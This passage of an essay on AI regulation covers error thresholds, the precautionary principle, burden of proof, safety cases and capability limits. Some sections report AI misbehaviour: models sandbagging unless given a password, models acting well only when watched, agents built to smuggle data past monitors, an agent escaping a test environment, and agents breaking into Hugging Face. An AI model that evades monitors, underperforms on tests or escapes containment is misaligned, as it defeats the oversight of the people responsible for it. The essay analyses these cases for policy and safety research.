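When an agency decides whether to permit something in the future, the best standard is much closer to *F*/(*F* + *M*). For example, an examiner should want more assurance about someone who will drive a tanker of hazardous chemicals than about someone who will drive a family car. But one decision can involve both kinds of case. A drug regulator rules on future sales, but the possibility of refusal also affects which drugs a company tries to develop years earlier.

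A large AI developer would be in much the same position if it needed permission to release a model, because it pays for training first. Suppose a strict regulator refuses release when the probability of serious danger exceeds 10%, and a lenient one refuses when it exceeds 50%. One developer is considering a harmless vaccine-design model that would cost 20 to train and earn 30 if released. Because the model resembles a dangerous biology model, the strict regulator would refuse it 40% of the time and the lenient one 20%. The developer can therefore expect to earn 18 under the strict rule and 24 under the lenient one, so it builds the model only under the lenient rule. A second developer is considering a dangerous model with the same cost and earnings, but refusal rates of 90% and 60%. Its expected earnings are 3 and 12, so it gives up under either rule. Compared with the lenient rule, the strict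 rule prevents a useful model from being built and stops no additional dangerous one.

The conclusion changes if the dangerous model would earn 60 if approved. Its expected earnings are then 6 under the strict rule and 24 under the lenient one, so only the strict rule deters its developer, and a lenient regulator would approve the model 40% of the time. Kaplow admits that the facts needed to choose between such rules are hard to find. His analysis nevertheless shows that a proposal leaves out deterrence if it considers only the models already awaiting a decision.

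The rule also affects whether a developer wants to test its models. If a regulator permits untested models, a test can only hurt the developer's chances of release, whereas a developer whose regulator refuses them has to test to get to market.

### Who should weigh the errors

Philosophers of science have similarly debated whether scientists should consider the costs of error when they decide what to accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists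 had demanded before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that it matters but drew the opposite conclusion about the scientist's job, which he thought was to report a probability rather than accept or reject the hypothesis. Suppose a laboratory finds no live virus in a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. That might be enough evidence for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the claim that the batch is safe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. The doctor and the vet can apply their own thresholds if they are given a probability instead.

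Rudner had already answered that someone who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and that accepting it also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view.

Douglas (2000) raises a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which examines research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. A false positive in this research tends to lead to too much regulation, which costs industry money, and a false negative to too little, which harms public health. Scientists make choices that favour one error or the other long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin for two years. Pathologists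 have since evaluated the rat liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 a panel of seven, working at the paper industry's request, settled the slides they disagreed on by majority vote. Their count led the state of Maine to relax its rules. An official who saw only the final figures could not have known how the panel had treated the borderline slides.

AI evaluators face borderline cases too. Suppose that in the ten-task test of banking software, a model clearly succeeds on three tasks and finds two more flaws only after an ambiguous hint. The evaluators will reject the null hypothesis that the model lacks the ability if they count those two, which makes the score five, but not if they leave them out, which makes it three.

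Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue against letting social values settle such questions. They point out that a significance threshold only helps to establish one experimental result, while scientists accept a broader claim after several methods have ruled out the alternatives. They add that relying on social values would invite wishful thinking and make scientific disputes harder to resolve, since people disagree about values too. They concede that the case for considering the costs of error is stronger when scientists advise policymakers or have to work quickly. Both conditions usually apply to an evaluation in the weeks before a model's release.

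Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the best starting point for AI, because investors, hospitals and regulators all read the same evaluations, but errors have very different consequences for each of them. An evaluator who skews the result to protect the public makes it less useful to everyone else, and readers cannot correct for this if they don't know about it. Douglas's rat liver example shows that a single probability is not enough. The evaluators of the banking model could report both scores and describe the hint, but they cannot do this for every small choice they make, so their work will still contain some judgements about which error is worse.

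### What it is worth to wait

A larger study reduces both kinds of error. Douglas notes that a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a 1% increase in cancer, yet even a two-year study with 200 rats in total cost about $3 million. Whether to pay or wait for more evidence also depends on the consequences of error.

Suppose *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, as for the tax office's clause. At a probability of 5%, which is below the threshold, not acting is the better choice and has an expected cost of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Someone who could learn the truth first would avoid both errors, so perfect information is worth 0.45. It is worth 0.9 at a probability of 10%, where acting and not acting have the same expected cost. At 50% it is worth only 0.5, because acting is then the better choice and the only possible error is a false alarm, which has a cost of 1.

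Real evidence is less reliable, so the next table also gives the value of checking the trend at the end of 2027. That check would indicate the correct answer 80% of the time.

| Probability of the claim | Best choice without more evidence | Value of perfect information | Value of the trend check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do not act | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 10% | Either | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50% | Act | 0.50 | 0 |

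The check doesn't help the person who starts at 50% decide. Even if it shows that the trend has broken, her probability falls only to 20%, which is still above the threshold, so she would pay for the clause either way. The need for more evidence is a good reason to delay only if some possible result would change the decision.

Evidence, however good, cannot inform a decision that has already been made. If the head of the tax office has to sign in June 2027, a check in December will come too late, but she might extend the old contract for a few months to wait for it. If her initial probability is 5%, the extension is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 0.17 times the price of the clause.

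Nobody knows in advance when it will be too late to act on a dangerous capability. Suppose a regulator thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real and could learn the truth by waiting a year. Taking a precaution now has an expected loss of 0.5. Waiting leads to no loss if the danger is unreal or the warning comes in time, but a loss of 9 if the danger is real and the harm comes first. If *q* is the chance that a real danger causes harm before the warning comes, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × *q* × 9, or 4.5*q*. The regulator should act now if *q* is more than one in nine.

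The threshold also depends on whether people can undo a mistake. If a regulator can lift a precaution after a year, the loss from a false alarm might fall from 1 to 0.3, which reduces the threshold from 10% to about 3%. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall downloaded copies. This favours keeping the weights private while useful evidence is still on its way. But precautions can also do irreversible harm. A company that closes a research group may never reassemble it, and a patient may die waiting for a treatment that a precaution delays.

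### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The formula sets an awkwardly low threshold when a miss would be vastly worse than a false alarm. If a miss would be a billion times as bad, the threshold is about one in a billion. Jeffrey discusses a mild case from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends looking for knowledge even though the search may be hopeless. With the numbers Jeffrey suggests "for amusement", the search is worthwhile at a probability of only 0.001. He compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies a religious life because the possible reward is so great.

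In a modern version, known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a magical reward. However small a chance the man gives to this promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Critics of AI safety policy worry that, in the same way, anyone who can describe how AI might kill everybody could demand almost any precaution with almost no evidence. A doubter would face another devil's proof, having to show that the chance was below one in a billion.

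One reply is that precautions can also carry a tiny chance of disaster. Stopping one developer might let a more reckless one take the lead, or delay a vaccine that would have ended a pandemic. If a precaution is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one of the same size, the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works against someone who offers only a bare possibility, but not against someone with evidence that one of the two is even slightly more likely, because a slight difference in probability multiplied by an enormous harm is still a large expected harm.

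Another reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. If the stranger doubles the reward, the man can at least halve the probability, and the offer gets no better. This reply works well against someone who can invent any number, but less well for human extinction, because the size of that loss depends mainly on how many people there are or will be, not on who is describing it.

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a cut-off, such as one in a million, much as most people do when they cross a road. But a government that ignored a thousand independent risks of one in two million each would be ignoring a combined risk of about one in 2,000, and it could ignore almost any danger by dividing it into parts small enough to fall below the cut-off. Others would limit how bad any outcome can count as, so that no stakes are large enough to overwhelm a tiny probability, but then the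 deaths of another billion people would hardly count once an outcome was near the limit.

Each of these replies has problems, and a simpler reason for caution is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion probability for an event that has never happened. Anyone who derives such a figure from a chain of reasoning has a far greater than one-in-a-billion chance of having made a mistake. This undermines the demand for precautions based on a one-in-a-billion chance as much as a doubter's assurance that the chance is no higher.

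Many arguments about AI do not involve such tiny probabilities. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance is not in the position of Pascal or the man with the wallet. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are much less likely than that in any one year. A doubter who thinks 5% is far too high should give reasons for a lower estimate, because calling the argument a mugging does not show that the probability is tiny.

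## Whether developers must prove safety or critics must prove danger

A 5% chance of disaster would justify many precautions, but people who argue about AI rarely agree that the chance is 5%, so someone must produce evidence. Environmental lawyers have long disputed who should have to produce it when scientists do not yet understand a threat. The dispute centres on the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strict version.

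### Two versions of precaution

Governments adopted the mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration (1992), at a United Nations conference on the environment. They agreed that if a threat is serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote the strict version, the Wingspread Statement (1998). They wanted the proponent of a potentially harmful activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof.

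Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and the only study so far suggests that it harms fish. The Rio Declaration lets officials order a filter without waiting for a second study. The Wingspread Statement requires the factory to show that the solvent is safe, so if later studies are inconclusive, the factory may not discharge any. Rio's mild version lowers the standard of proof for people who want a precaution, while Wingspread's strict version moves the burden of persuasion to people who want to go ahead. Even then, critics keep a small burden of production, because they have to point to a threat before the factory must answer.

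The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids every option, though he largely accepted the mild version. Banning a pesticide may spare wildlife but let malaria spread, so a rule against anything that might do serious harm forbids both the pesticide and the ban. In his view, the rule seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. An official who applied it to a new medical AI could not release the model, because its advice might kill patients, or withhold it, because patients might die without it.

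Daniel Steel answered Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the rule that recommends it must not also forbid it, and people should prefer the less burdensome of the consistent precautions. Suppose the rule is to take precautions whenever an activity could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. If an AI model could plausibly help someone make a pandemic virus, the rule requires a precaution, such as a three-month delay to add safeguards. Officials then apply the same rule to the delay. If nobody can describe a plausible way for the delay to cause a catastrophe, the rule permits it, and the paralysis Sunstein described does not arise. If the delay would probably let a reckless rival release a worse model first, officials have to look for another precaution, perhaps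 one that binds the rival too.

Steel's reply works, but it depends heavily on what counts as plausible. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses the precautionary principle to argue for a duty of caution about artificial general intelligence. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. He concludes that even an AI with the right goals might inherit this liability. But this evidence comes from only one generally intelligent species, which has not died out. An official who accepted so little evidence for a plausible route to catastrophe would probably have to accept equally weak arguments about the harm of delay, and would again be unable to decide.

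### Why developers might bear the burden

The developer of a powerful AI model creates the risk and collects the revenue, while most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it. Suppose that withholding a harmless model would cost 50 from either the developer's or the public's perspective, and that releasing a dangerous one would do 5,000 in damage. The public is better off if the model is withheld whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so a developer worth 200 would withhold the model only if that chance exceeded 50/250, or 20%. At a 5% chance of danger, the company would release the model even though the public would be better off if it did not.

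This is a strong reason for the public to set the threshold. It does not settle who should produce the evidence, since a regulator could set the threshold at 1% and do all the testing itself. The possibility of irreversible harm is a better reason to put that burden on the developer. While the evidence is inconclusive, the default should usually be to keep the model unreleased, because that mistake can be corrected by releasing it later. The developer is then the one seeking a change, and it can pay for tests out of the expected profits.

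In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should put the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to make a positive case that its risks are below levels the regulator has set. The alternative is to presume that a model is safe if evaluators look for danger and find none. Under that rule, a model could pass only because a small team with two weeks' access ran out of time.

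Other industries already require developers to prove safety, as Wasil and colleagues propose for AI. In the United States, the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and Feynman warned that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers fully understood the damage. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not show that a strange behaviour is harmless just because it has done no harm so far.

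For AI, they suggest a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and a widespread loss of human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these figures only as illustrations and don't say what period they cover, which a real rule would have to specify. For example, a risk of 1 in 100,000 a day is about 1 in 270 over a year.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also puts the burden on developers but asks for much more. He thinks they should show that their AI will be safe whatever its abilities, however long people use it and whatever it learns. He concedes that this is "a very high standard to meet", comparable to showing that a particular pit bull is safe for everyone, and that the best anyone can hope for is some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. His standard is another devil's proof, which Wasil and colleagues avoid,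 at least in theory, by naming a level of risk above zero.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then their engineers had mostly followed design rules, which did not push them to think about everything that might go wrong. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a board or regulator decides whether to accept it.

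*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for an imaginary model. The case starts with its scope, the situation the argument covers. In this example, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to the staff. The scope allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

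The developer then states the objective, which here is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. To show that the model meets this objective, the developer in the sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into red lines, which are specific abilities the model must not have, and argues that the model crosses none of them. The evidence includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, advice from the experts who helped choose the red lines, results from the developer's own tests and from attacks by outsiders, and a forecast of how much users might improve the model.

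Buhl and colleagues state that the system counts as unsafe unless the argument for its safety is convincing. A reviewer therefore only has to show that the list of red lines omits a serious one, or that the tests might have failed to bring out an ability, rather than prove that the model is dangerous.

The weak point of the sketch is its numerical risk threshold, which is hard to verify by testing. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials, the probability that it never fails is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 3. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 per trial, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. To show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure. Running millions of copies for one year would not help much, because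 they would all share the same flaws.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem and get round it by calculating a system's failure rate from those of its parts. If a pump fails once in 100 attempts and so does its backup, both should fail together once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. They were not independent at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. An AI developer might likewise multiply the failure rates of a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a monitor that checks the answers. But a trick that gets past one may well get past the other, especially if both run on similar models, and engineers understand a neural network far less well than a pump. For now, a failure rate such as one in ten million is more a developer's hope than something it can demonstrate.

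Developers can also look for evidence other than failure counts. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about what a model does, how it works inside and how the developer trained it. Because a model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test, they suggest testing the developer's tools for examining a model's internals. Researchers train some models to follow instructions sincerely and others to follow them only when someone is watching, so that all behave alike in the test. The developer passes if its tools can pick out the deceptive models. As of 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which such tools had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

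Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. Claude Mythos 5, for example, solved too many of METR's hardest tasks for METR to give an upper bound. Newer work therefore tries to argue that a capable model is safe because of its safeguards. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might leak its secrets. One team builds models that try to smuggle data out of a copy of the workplace, to test whether the monitoring stops them. The developer then has to argue that these models were at least as good at smuggling data as the real agent would be, that the monitoring works as well in the real workplace as in the copy, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

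The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a safety case can fail. One that assumed OpenAI's agents could not communicate would have been wrong, though a reviewer might have caught the assumption if somebody had written it down.

Critics in older industries warn that a long, orderly safety case can give false assurance, because safety cases are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to detect. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities.

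### The objection that this amounts to a ban

If nobody knows how to show that an advanced model is safe, then requiring developers to show it amounts to a ban. The requirement would make sense if engineers knew that certain kinds of model were safe, because developers could then show that they had built one of those. Without that knowledge, a legislature that demanded proof would be banning advanced AI without admitting it. It would sound moderate and avoid having to defend an open ban.

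A rule that developers must explain in advance why a product is safe for everyone would have stopped many useful things. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Edward Jenner vaccinated his first patient against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus was. Under such a rule, people would have waited generations for either treatment. Aspirin can also cause serious bleeding, so it could not have been called safe for everyone, even though it has done far more good than harm.

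Delay can also harm people, but its victims are hard to see. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the injured patients can be identified and can sue, but when it holds back a good one, the people who die for lack of it seldom know that it existed. If an AI model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, six months of extra testing would lead to 5,000 deaths that the model could have prevented. If the testing would reliably reveal whether the model will cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people, the delay would save more lives than it loses only if the chance of the disaster is above 5%. AI that discovers treatments is more like medicine than aviation, which supporters of strict rules often cite and where too much caution mainly makes tickets more expensive.

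A burden of proof also constrains only the developers who accept it. If careful companies wait for approval while careless ones skip it or work in countries that don't require it, the first company to build a dangerous system may be the one least able to control it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the idea that developers are the right people to ask for proof of safety. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to learn from smaller failures. They also argue that a model's safety depends on how people use it. A persuasive email could serve marketing or fraud, and the model writing it lacks the information to distinguish the two. They therefore think it is better to make society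 more resilient, for example by improving email filters and fixing software flaws faster. They are more worried about attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, which they argue would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one safeguard failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly people put it to use, so rapid progress in mathematics does not refute them. The break-in at Hugging Face is more of a problem for their view, because the agents attacked another company during a test. Slow adoption offered no protection, and only the developer was in a position to prevent the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about harm from people misusing a finished product. When the harm comes from a system still in the laboratory, somebody has to judge its safety before any customer has seen it, and the argument for asking the developer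 to do so is much stronger.

### Evidence in place of proof

The objection about bans applies most strongly to a demand for proof. A regulator could instead ask for evidence, or for a demonstration that the risk is below a stated level. For example, a developer might report that it paid skilled people to attack the model for 1,000 hours and that they failed to get dangerous help from it. The value of that report depends on how likely the attackers were to find a weakness if one existed.

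A stated risk limit gives developers a target they can reach only if someone can measure the risk. A limit of one in ten million fails that condition and would in effect restore the ban. A regulator could avoid this by choosing a narrower claim, such as that fewer than 1 in 1,000 serious attempts extract useful instructions for a biological weapon. About 3,000 independent attempts without a success would support that claim. Although the regulator would have to estimate separately how many attempts criminals will make and how much damage one success would do, a developer could pass or fail such a test within weeks.

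If a rule names particular tests, developers will learn to pass them, and the tests may remain in force after models can recognise them. The regulator should probably let a developer substitute better evidence, such as an argument based on how it trained the model, and should be able to reject a passing result that has become weak evidence of safety.

This answers the objection that the burden is impossible to meet, but not the objections of people who are waiting for a treatment or who fear a careless rival. They object to the harm a precaution can cause, which depends on how long the tests take and who else has to run them. The threshold should take that harm into account, and sometimes it will be great enough to justify releasing a model with an incomplete safety case.

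### Two demands about superintelligence

Superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is the hardest case because nobody can test it before someone builds it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who helped to found modern AI research.

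Under the statement, developers may not build until they have persuaded scientists and the public. Its standard of proof is lower than Yampolskiy's, because scientists can reach a consensus without certainty, but it may still be very hard to meet. The signatories do not say how broad the consensus must be, and a determined minority of researchers could block it for decades, for good reasons or bad ones. The requirement of public support rests on the argument that the people who would bear the harm should have a say, not on evidence of safety. It could therefore keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist were satisfied.

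After the events of 2026, some campaigners thought governments had waited long enough for evidence of danger. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged them to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". To enforce a prohibition, governments that do not trust each other would need to check that nobody was training a forbidden model, probably by tracking AI chips and what people use them for.

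OpenAI once gave great weight to the difficulty of stopping superintelligence. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman, still the company's chief executive and president, took a different position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as part of keeping people in control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

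OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". To pass each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, this proposal puts the burden on the developer, but it lets developers continue by default until they reach a limit, whereas the Statement's default is that nobody may start.

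Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism was fair in December 2026, when the proposal did not require developers to demonstrate anything, but it may be too harsh about the intention behind it. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

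### Measuring when a limit applies

A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed using perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Perplexity expresses a model's loss as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but he sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

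Loss measures only the early stage of training, so a limit on loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss at OpenAI hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in reasoning during that time.

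Kaplan's second worry is that a developer could cheat, at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on the test text it uses, so companies are hard to compare even if all of them are honest.

Third, a limit on the first stage would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the time to find better training methods.

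Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best of those models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the best models gained ten points a year, models held at the limit would still gain about five. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, which might put far more into the later stages of training if the limit restricted the first stage. Even if it does apply, the limit would only halve the rate of progress, whereas Altman and Brockman's proposal is meant to keep a developer from passing a limit at all until it has shown its safeguards.

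The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic difficulty in response to OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". If nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to evade its monitors, nobody can say where to set the first limit, and a developer could build a dangerous model before it had to demonstrate anything.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are much closer to what people fear. If a developer had to prove safety once any one of the measures reached its limit, it could not escape that burden by distorting a single score, though there would be more false alarms. But the developer produces all of these figures itself, often months before release, and outsiders can check them only if it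 gives them access.

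## When the developer holds the evidence

An outsider who wants to show that an AI model is dangerous or harmless usually needs test results, training records and details of how the developer's own staff use it. The developer has all of these and decides who sees them. Judges often face the same imbalance and have two main ways to correct it. They can put the burden of proof on the side that holds the evidence, or they can assume that any evidence that side withholds would hurt its case.

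### Access as a reason for the burden

In England, a motorist accused of driving without a licence has to prove that he had one. He only needs to produce it, whereas when records were on paper, the police might have had to write to every council that issued licences to show that he didn't. The same reasoning supports putting the burden of proof on AI developers. Anthropic, for example, can look up an unreleased model's test score in a minute, which a critic has no way to find out.

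Courts don't always apply this reasoning. A man accused of theft knows better than anyone whether he did it, but he doesn't have to prove his innocence. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, the parents argued that the school district should bear the burden because it knew more than they did. Justice O'Connor replied that people very often have to prove things their opponents know more about. She added that Congress had already addressed the imbalance by letting parents see the school's records and get an independent expert to evaluate their child. Justice Ginsburg dissented, partly because she thought the school was better placed to defend its own plan. If O'Connor was right, a legislature can correct unequal access to evidence by requiring disclosure, without shifting the burden of proof.

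A developer can also hold the evidence without knowing the answer. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree about how much of a recent speed-up in their work came from AI. If a regulator made the company prove a figure, the company might fail even if it had hidden nothing. The argument from access is strongest for facts a developer can look up, such as a test score, and much weaker for questions its own scientists cannot settle.

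### What silence can show

In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. When the boy sued, in *Armory v Delamirie*, the judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Courts still draw unfavourable inferences when a party withholds evidence that only it can supply.

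Courts limit when they will hold missing evidence against a party. English courts draw an inference against a silent party only if there is already some other evidence on the point and the party has no good reason to stay silent. American federal judges may tell a jury to presume that lost emails and other electronic records were unfavourable only if the company that lost them meant to keep them from the other side.

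Bayes' rule shows why a developer's reason for withholding test results matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's unpublished results are worrying. The developer would withhold worrying results 90% of the time and reassuring results 30% of the time. Silence is then three times as likely if the results are worrying, so the outsider's estimate should rise from 20% to about 43%. But if the tests contain trade secrets, the developer might withhold even reassuring results 80% of the time, and silence would raise the estimate only to about 22%.

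In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this kind of inference can force disclosure. In a simple example, five developers have models that carry risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its own figure without any disadvantage to itself. If all of them stay silent, outsiders will assume the average, 3%, so the two safest developers publish. Outsiders then assume 4% for the rest, so the developer at 3% publishes, followed by the one at 4%. Only the riskiest developer stays silent, and outsiders can infer that it is the riskiest. The process stalls if publishing puts developers at a large enough disadvantage, for example by teaching rivals how to build better models.

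An adverse inference is also impossible if the developer has not run the test, because there are no results to withhold. A developer that expects outsiders to assume the worst about withheld results has a reason to run fewer tests. A rule that only punishes withholding may therefore reduce the amount of evidence, unless the developer also has a burden of production that requires it to test.

### How trigger rules assign the burden

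Since 2023 the leading AI companies have voluntarily taken on some of this burden in written safety policies. The policies contain trigger rules, which commit a company in advance to specified safeguards if specified evidence appears. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. It also promises safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

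When test results are inconclusive, whether a company must add safeguards depends on what it promised. Suppose a model succeeds on two of the ten banking-security tasks described earlier, which is too few to show that it has the capability and too many to rule it out. The company can release the model without safeguards if it promised them only when the capability is shown, but it must add them if it promised them unless the capability is ruled out.

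The wording also affects the company's incentive to look hard. If only a positive finding triggers safeguards, a short, careless test saves the company money because it is cheap to run and unlikely to find anything. If safeguards apply unless the test rules the ability out, the company needs a test good enough to convince a sceptical reader, since an inconclusive result leaves the safeguards in place. The second wording loses this advantage if the company also decides what counts as convincing.

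### Why a rule-out test can fail

Poor prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. In the banking example, the test rules out the ability only if the model fails all ten tasks, which a capable model would rarely do. But if clumsy instructions cut its success rate from 30% to 10%, it will fail all ten 35% of the time, as often as a model that lacks the ability. Adding tasks increases statistical power, but even a thousand tasks would give a misleading result if the instructions were just as clumsy.

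A model might also perform below its ability when tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few high-quality examples often restored the full ability, but training was less reliable without such examples. Evaluators may not have these examples for a dangerous ability that no human expert can demonstrate.

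Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons to distrust a test run just before release. A model may recognise that it is being tested. Some of the worst harm could also come earlier, while staff use the model inside the company, and the danger may depend as much on how well they monitor it as on the model itself. Apollo is a safety laboratory that sells monitoring tools, which are closely related to such evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access. But its main example, the Hugging Face break-in, is a good one. The break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have prevented it.

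Tests can also become too easy. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread in which a critic complained that a developer's model had nearly reached the top score on all of the developer's tests of AI research ability. Such tests provide very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic speed-up of research. The developer also had a survey in which heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up, but a commenter did not believe it because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

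Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a similar survey in arguing that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence about a model that many people had used for months, but this evidence would not have been available when the company had to decide whether to release it.

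### Three threshold decisions

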